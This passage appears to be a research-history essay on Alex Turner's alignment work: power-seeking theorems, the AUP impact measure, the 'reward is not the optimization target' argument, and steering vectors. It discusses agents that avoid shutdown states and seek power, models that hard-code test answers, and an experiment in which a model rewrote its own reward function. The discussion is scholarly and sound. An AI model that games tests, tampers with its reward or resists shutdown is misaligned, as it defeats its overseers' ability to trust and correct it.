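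The condition is much easier to meet for agents that care only about their long-run average reward. The time it takes to arrive doesn't matter to them, so one set of final states, or of loops that the agent can stay in, only needs to contain a copy of the other. The five-state world and Pac-Man both meet this condition. In Pac-Man, a player caught by a ghost stays on one game-over screen forever, while a player who escapes can still reach thousands of other endings. Most reward functions therefore make it optimal to escape, even if they are unrelated to the game's score.

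The argument for staying alive depends on small details of the model. Filan asked what would happen if the game always ended on the same screen, regardless of how the player did. Turner agreed that the argument would then no longer hold for these agents, and that they would be a poor model of how one would expect a smart agent to behave.

Seeking POWER isn't always optimal. Turner's example is a person who can teleport everywhere on Earth except one place, and who could spend an extra moment upgrading the teleporter to reach that place too. The upgrade gives them more power, but for most destinations it wastes time. Turner and colleagues give a small world of this kind, in which the action that leads to POWER of 3/4 is optimal for only a third of reward functions, while the alternative leads to POWER of 2/3 and is optimal for the rest.

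Turner first proposed a more general relationship between options and optimal behaviour, but it fails for certain reward distributions. In *2019 Review Rewrite*, he concedes that it "just isn't true in general" and replaces it with sufficient conditions. The remaining theorems cover optimal behaviour in finite worlds that the agent can fully observe, and how much they imply about real AI systems is a separate question.

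*Alex Turner's Research, Comprehensive Information Gathering*, written by a researcher who spent a month studying Turner's work, praises the definition for being simple and intuitive and for using only very basic mathematics. These qualities are close to those Turner said in 2019 that a good formalism should have.

### The routine in 2021

By the time of the AXRP interview, Turner had a more settled account of how he worked. He looked for "the most trivial example" that still confused him about some part of a question, and wrote down many such examples. He also kept a list of problems he hadn't solved. When he understood something new, for instance that an agent's discount rate changes which actions are optimal, he went through the list to see whether he could now solve any. If he couldn't, he went back to other work, often AUP.

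This could be slow. For about a year, Turner returned every three months or so to the problem of extending his results beyond very specific cases, and several of these attempts failed before he found the right form of the idea. His stories about staring at a whiteboard for an hour make the process seem faster than it was.

### What Turner had already read

In both stories, Turner did a lot of reading before he had the insight. His hour with the AUP problem followed a summer of reading. He doesn't say what he read or how much it helped, but some of it probably did, because he recognised attainable utility as an optimal value function, a standard concept in reinforcement learning that he would have met in a textbook. The tactic of assuming unlimited computing power also came from others. He credits the example of Shannon and Marcus Hutter, who had designed a general AI that would need infinite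 computation, and he cites an earlier essay on the method.

None of this flatly contradicts the 2019 post, which leaves room for learning tools. But by the time Turner introduced AUP, he also knew some rival answers to the question of what impact is. *Towards a New Impact Measure* lists things that impact isn't, or isn't quite, including an agent's ability to reach different states, which other researchers had already used as the basis for a measure. A reader who took the 2019 advice literally and started working on a problem without that summer behind them would be trying something Turner hadn't done.

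The stories are also weak evidence that relaxation works. Turner picked them because relaxation had worked, and he doesn't say how often he tried it and failed. He warns that it works badly on a problem that isn't well posed, such as free will. But his own problem arguably wasn't well posed when he reached the whiteboard, since he couldn't say what impact was. A researcher may therefore not be able to tell in advance whether the warning applies.

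The paper from his qualifying exam doesn't fit MIRI's advice to let questions guide reading, either. Turner read it because his adviser required it, before he had the question it helped him answer. He could hardly have searched for it at the whiteboard, because he didn't yet know he needed a different way to describe an agent's options.

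## What testing his own ideas caught and missed

Turner tried to break AUP, as the last step of his 2019 post recommends. For several weeks he thought the idea was probably "secretly and horribly bad", and he kept looking for an obvious loophole that would make him start over, but he never found one. More than a year later, in a footnote to *Problem relaxation as a tactic*, he wrote that AUP did have loopholes, but that they weren't obvious and wouldn't have justified starting over.

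In this kind of search, the researcher tests a formula by imagining an agent that earns as much AUP reward as possible and looking for situations where it would still do damage. Every such test assumes that the agent maximises the reward its designers wrote down, so these tests can't reveal that training might not produce such an agent.

Turner also asked whether the project was worth doing. Someone who recommended a grant for his work worried about its "somewhat dubious philosophical assumptions", so Turner asked forum readers for their best reasons to be pessimistic about impact measures. He came to share some of the pessimism. He reasoned that if developers could build powerful AI but not align it, impact measures would protect people only until the first developer set the penalty too low or dropped it. He carried on because the work kept producing surprising results and interesting theory.

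In his September 2021 interview on AXRP, he added that AUP didn't deal with inner alignment, or whether a trained system ends up with the objective its designers trained it on. He also thought maximising an objective was the wrong frame for a safe AI. Ten months later, he rejected the premise that training with rewards produces a system that tries to maximise them.

### The assumption about reward

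In *Reward is not the optimization target*, Turner (2022) argues that reward shapes a system's habits during training, and that the system need not aim for reward at all. A standard textbook describes reinforcement learning as learning what to do "so as to maximize a numerical reward signal", from which readers can easily conclude that a well-trained system aims for reward.

One of the simplest training methods, called REINFORCE, shows what he means. After each action, it changes the network's weights θ as follows:

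new θ = old θ + α × R × (the gradient of log p)

Here p is the probability the network gave to the action it took, and the gradient is the direction of change that makes that action more likely. R is the reward that followed, and α sets the overall size of the changes.

In a made-up example, a robot has a single weight, θ, and puts trash in the bin with probability 1/(1 + e^−θ). At θ = 0 the probability is 50%, and the gradient is 0.5. With α = 1, a reward of 1 for binning the trash raises θ to 0.5 and the probability to 62%. A reward of 2 would instead raise the probability to 73%, and a reward of 0 would leave it at 50%. The reward only determines how far the weight moves, so the robot could become very tidy without representing reward anywhere.

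Turner doubts that a smarter robot would seize the button its trainer presses to reward it, even if it worked out what the button did. Training has strengthened the robot's habits of noticing trash and putting it away, but not any thoughts about the button, because the robot hasn't had any. If the robot cares about tidy rooms, it can also foresee that pressing the button would train it to care about buttons and leave the trash where it is.

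Turner argues that when designers select systems for getting a lot of reward, the systems need not end up aiming for reward. He points out that evolution selected people for passing on their genes, yet few people make that their main aim. Mathematicians have proved that some learning methods converge on an optimal policy, but those proofs assume that the system explores very thoroughly. A real robot can't do that, because trying every action at least once would soon destroy it.

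Turner has since narrowed some of his claims. In November 2022 he corrected his account of what reward reinforces, and in September 2023 he added that the essay was about methods like the one above. He now thinks he also overlooked that language models learn about reward from text before reinforcement learning starts, so reinforcement learning could strengthen thoughts about reward from the beginning. He therefore considers reward-seeking more likely than he did in 2022, though he still doesn't expect it to arise spontaneously.

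Critics argue that reward is the target after all because models sometimes cheat, for example by hard-coding the answers to a programming test. Turner answers that such a model has found an unintended way to pass the test, which doesn't show that it seeks reward for its own sake. He cites an Anthropic experiment that gradually nudged a model towards rewriting its own reward function, which the model did in only 8 of 33,000 trials. The low rate supports his view on tampering, but a model could also choose actions for the sake of reward without tampering, and nobody has a reliable test for that.

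### What remains of the power-seeking theorems

The theorems describe optimal policies, so they remain true however training works. In the five-state world, most far-sighted agents would still do best by going to the hub. But a system that learns by trial and error might go to A first, receive some reward there, go back more often, and rarely find out that B, beyond the hub, gives more reward.

Turner and colleagues had treated optimal policies as a reasonable stand-in for highly intelligent agents and left learned policies to future work. Turner later added disclaimers to the paper. In the abstract published in 2021, Turner and colleagues mention agents that seek power in pursuit of "the objectives we specify for them". The revised abstract has "their objectives" instead, which no longer implies that a system's objectives are the ones its designers wrote down.

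*Parametrically Retargetable Decision-Makers Tend To Seek Power* (Turner and Tadepalli, 2022) replaces the assumption of optimality with retargetability, which roughly means that changing an agent's goal can redirect it to a different outcome. Suppose an agent in the five-state world considers two of the three final states, chosen at random, and goes to the better one. It misses the best state a third of the time. But averaged over all the ways of assigning three rewards to A, B and C, it still ends up beyond the hub two thirds of the time, as often as an optimal agent would. Turner thinks this result is more likely to apply to real systems, but for trained networks it still depends on assumptions about how a change in reward would change what the network learns.

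In *Instrumental convergence and power-seeking*, the philosopher David Thorstad (2026) accepts the theorems but thinks they show little even about agents that do maximise something. He points out that an agent acts on its own values, not on rearrangements of them. An agent with rewards of 0.9 at A, 0.5 at B and 0.1 at C goes to A. Most rearrangements of those rewards would send it to the hub, but this matters only if the agent could easily have ended up with one of them instead, which the theorems don't establish.

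Thorstad also imagines replacing the single shutdown state with "Dreamland", a large network of harmless states, such as counting sheep, that an agent can enter but never leave. The same counting argument implies that most reward functions would favour entering it. If that prediction is right, designers have an easy way to make agents safe. If it's wrong because a sensible agent would see all these states as much the same, counting states is also a poor guide to how agents will respond to shutdown. This objection, like Filan's question about a game that always ends on the same screen, doesn't depend on what reward does in training, so the theorems would be weak evidence about real systems even if Turner's essay on reward were wrong.

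### Turner's judgements in 2022 and 2024

In *Looking back on my alignment PhD*, Turner (2022) called AUP "pointless for AGI alignment" (AGI is AI with general abilities at least as good as a person's). He was still pleased that preserving an agent's ability to pursue one random objective had made the agent cautious in complicated environments.

When a reader asked why AUP was pointless, Turner replied that, like any reward function, it works only if people know how to turn rewards into stable habits inside a system. He added that anyone who knew how to do that could probably solve much more of alignment directly. He also expected low-impact systems to be much less competitive, and thought people would need an AI that could do something really important. One commenter, who had praised AUP in papers, thought Turner was going too far, because AUP could make some systems safer even if it didn't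 solve every problem.

Turner also wished he had stopped working on both impact measures and power-seeking "way earlier". Victoria Krakovna, a DeepMind researcher who had moved on from impact measures herself, asked why he regretted the work on power-seeking. He replied that it sounded unrealistic to him that someone would say, after the fact, that alignment might not have been solved without it. Krakovna found that plausible. She also said she had often shown the power-seeking paper to colleagues at DeepMind, especially reinforcement learning researchers, because a formal conference paper was a much better reference for them than the older informal arguments.

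This was a use for the paper, though an awkward one for Turner. Those researchers may have found the argument easier to accept because many of them shared the assumption about reward that he was about to reject. Krakovna later apologised to him for summarising the result carelessly in a talk.

By October 2024, Turner was proud of the 281 theorems in his thesis, but he sometimes fantasised about retracting *Optimal Policies Tend To Seek Power* so that it would stop misleading people into thinking that optimal policies are practically useful for forecasting what trained systems will do. He was fonder of the work on impact measures, but wrote that it had not yet mattered for advanced AI. A household robot running on a language model would probably understand that nobody wants broken vases, and would break one only by accident. He thought people might one day use AUP to teach AI agents to check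 with them before drastic actions, unless simply asking the agents to check turned out to be enough.

### Two explanations of the mistake

Training agents didn't expose Turner's mistake. In 2020 he showed that AUP worked in a large, chaotic game environment, but an agent that wants reward and an agent with habits that happen to earn it can behave identically in such a test. This weakens one explanation for the mistake, that he worked too independently and had too little contact with how people train AI systems. By his own estimate, though, he spent thousands of hours on theorems about agents that are optimal or trained by a good enough method.

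The other explanation is that he wasn't independent enough. In *Looking back on my alignment PhD*, he lists deferring too much to others among his mistakes. When a high-status person wrote something confusing, he assumed he was misreading it. He had also studied mathematics partly to catch up with researchers he admired. In *Reward is not the optimization target*, he says he did a doctorate on reinforcement learning theory and still believed that trained systems pursue reward.

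This explanation fits better because the textbooks contain the assumption. Turner's 2019 advice protects researchers from other people's solutions but lets them learn the field's tools, and he picked up the mistake along with them. Stress-testing didn't help because he used the same tools to look for flaws.

But more independence might not have been enough. Turner credits the insight to many conversations with Quintin Pope, another alignment researcher, who challenged his implicit assumptions. Pope's approach came partly from asking why neuroscientists don't wirehead themselves, that is, directly stimulate their own reward circuits. Others had also made part of the point in print. Turner cites a remark by the researcher Steven Byrnes and an earlier essay, *Utility ≠ Reward*, which distinguishes being optimised by a reward from optimising for it. Richard Ngo, another alignment researcher,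 commented that he had written something similar and that fewer people were making the mistake than Turner thought. Turner might have found the problem sooner by reading more of the alignment literature, which his 2019 post treats as mostly confused.

Another commenter doubted that all of Turner's "mistakes" were mistakes. The commenter argued that when a beginner finds a paper confusing, the beginner is usually wrong, so it makes sense to defer at first and less with experience. That seems right as a general policy, but it would not have helped here, because the assumption about reward hadn't confused Turner.

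Turner's preference for comfortable problems probably mattered as well. In the summer of 2019, Filan suggested that he put together an end-to-end picture of the alignment problem. Turner felt unready and told himself that it made more sense to read more papers first, which he later called a rationalisation. He kept to well-defined problems because proving theorems felt good. A complete picture would have had to include how training turns rewards into behaviour, so trying to build one might have exposed the gap three years earlier.

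### Steering vectors

At the end of 2022, Turner switched to experiments, partly because he was tired of arguing online. In January 2023 he was studying a neural network that moved a mouse through mazes towards cheese. He found a direction in the network's activations, the numbers it computes internally, that corresponded to the presence of cheese. When he subtracted that direction, the mouse ignored the cheese.

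Such a direction is called a steering vector. Turner and his team then tried the idea on GPT-2-XL, an OpenAI language model, using pairs of contrasting prompts:

new activation = old activation + c × (activation for "Love" − activation for "Hate")

The number c sets the strength of the effect. The method needs only one pair of prompts and no further training, and it can make the model's text more positive.

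After seeing the method work on only a few mazes, Turner wrote down that he was 60% confident it would be a big deal for language models. The method inspired dozens of papers over the next two years. One success can't show that 60% was the right number, but he had made a prediction that other people could check.

The idea was not entirely new, since Subramani et al. had coined the term "steering vector" in 2022. Turner now writes that he "(re?)discovered" the technique. The duplication probably did him little harm, because the cheese vector was the first thing he tried and he did much to popularise the method. But it is a counterexample to his impression in 2021 that he seldom repeated other people's work.

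Turner later used steering vectors at Google DeepMind to try to make Gemini, Google's language model, more truthful. On the first version of Gemini 1.5, they raised scores by more than 10% on TruthfulQA, a test of whether models repeat common misconceptions. On the second version, prompting alone worked much better than before, and the vectors no longer beat it. The team ended the project, and in January 2025 Turner added his expectations for the vectors to a public list of his mistakes. He recalled how strongly he had wanted to explain the result away. But unlike his search for loopholes in AUP, the comparison with prompting could prove him wrong even if he hadn't noticed a bad assumption.

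In 2026, researchers still use steering to study and test models, but it has not replaced training and prompting as the usual ways to control them.
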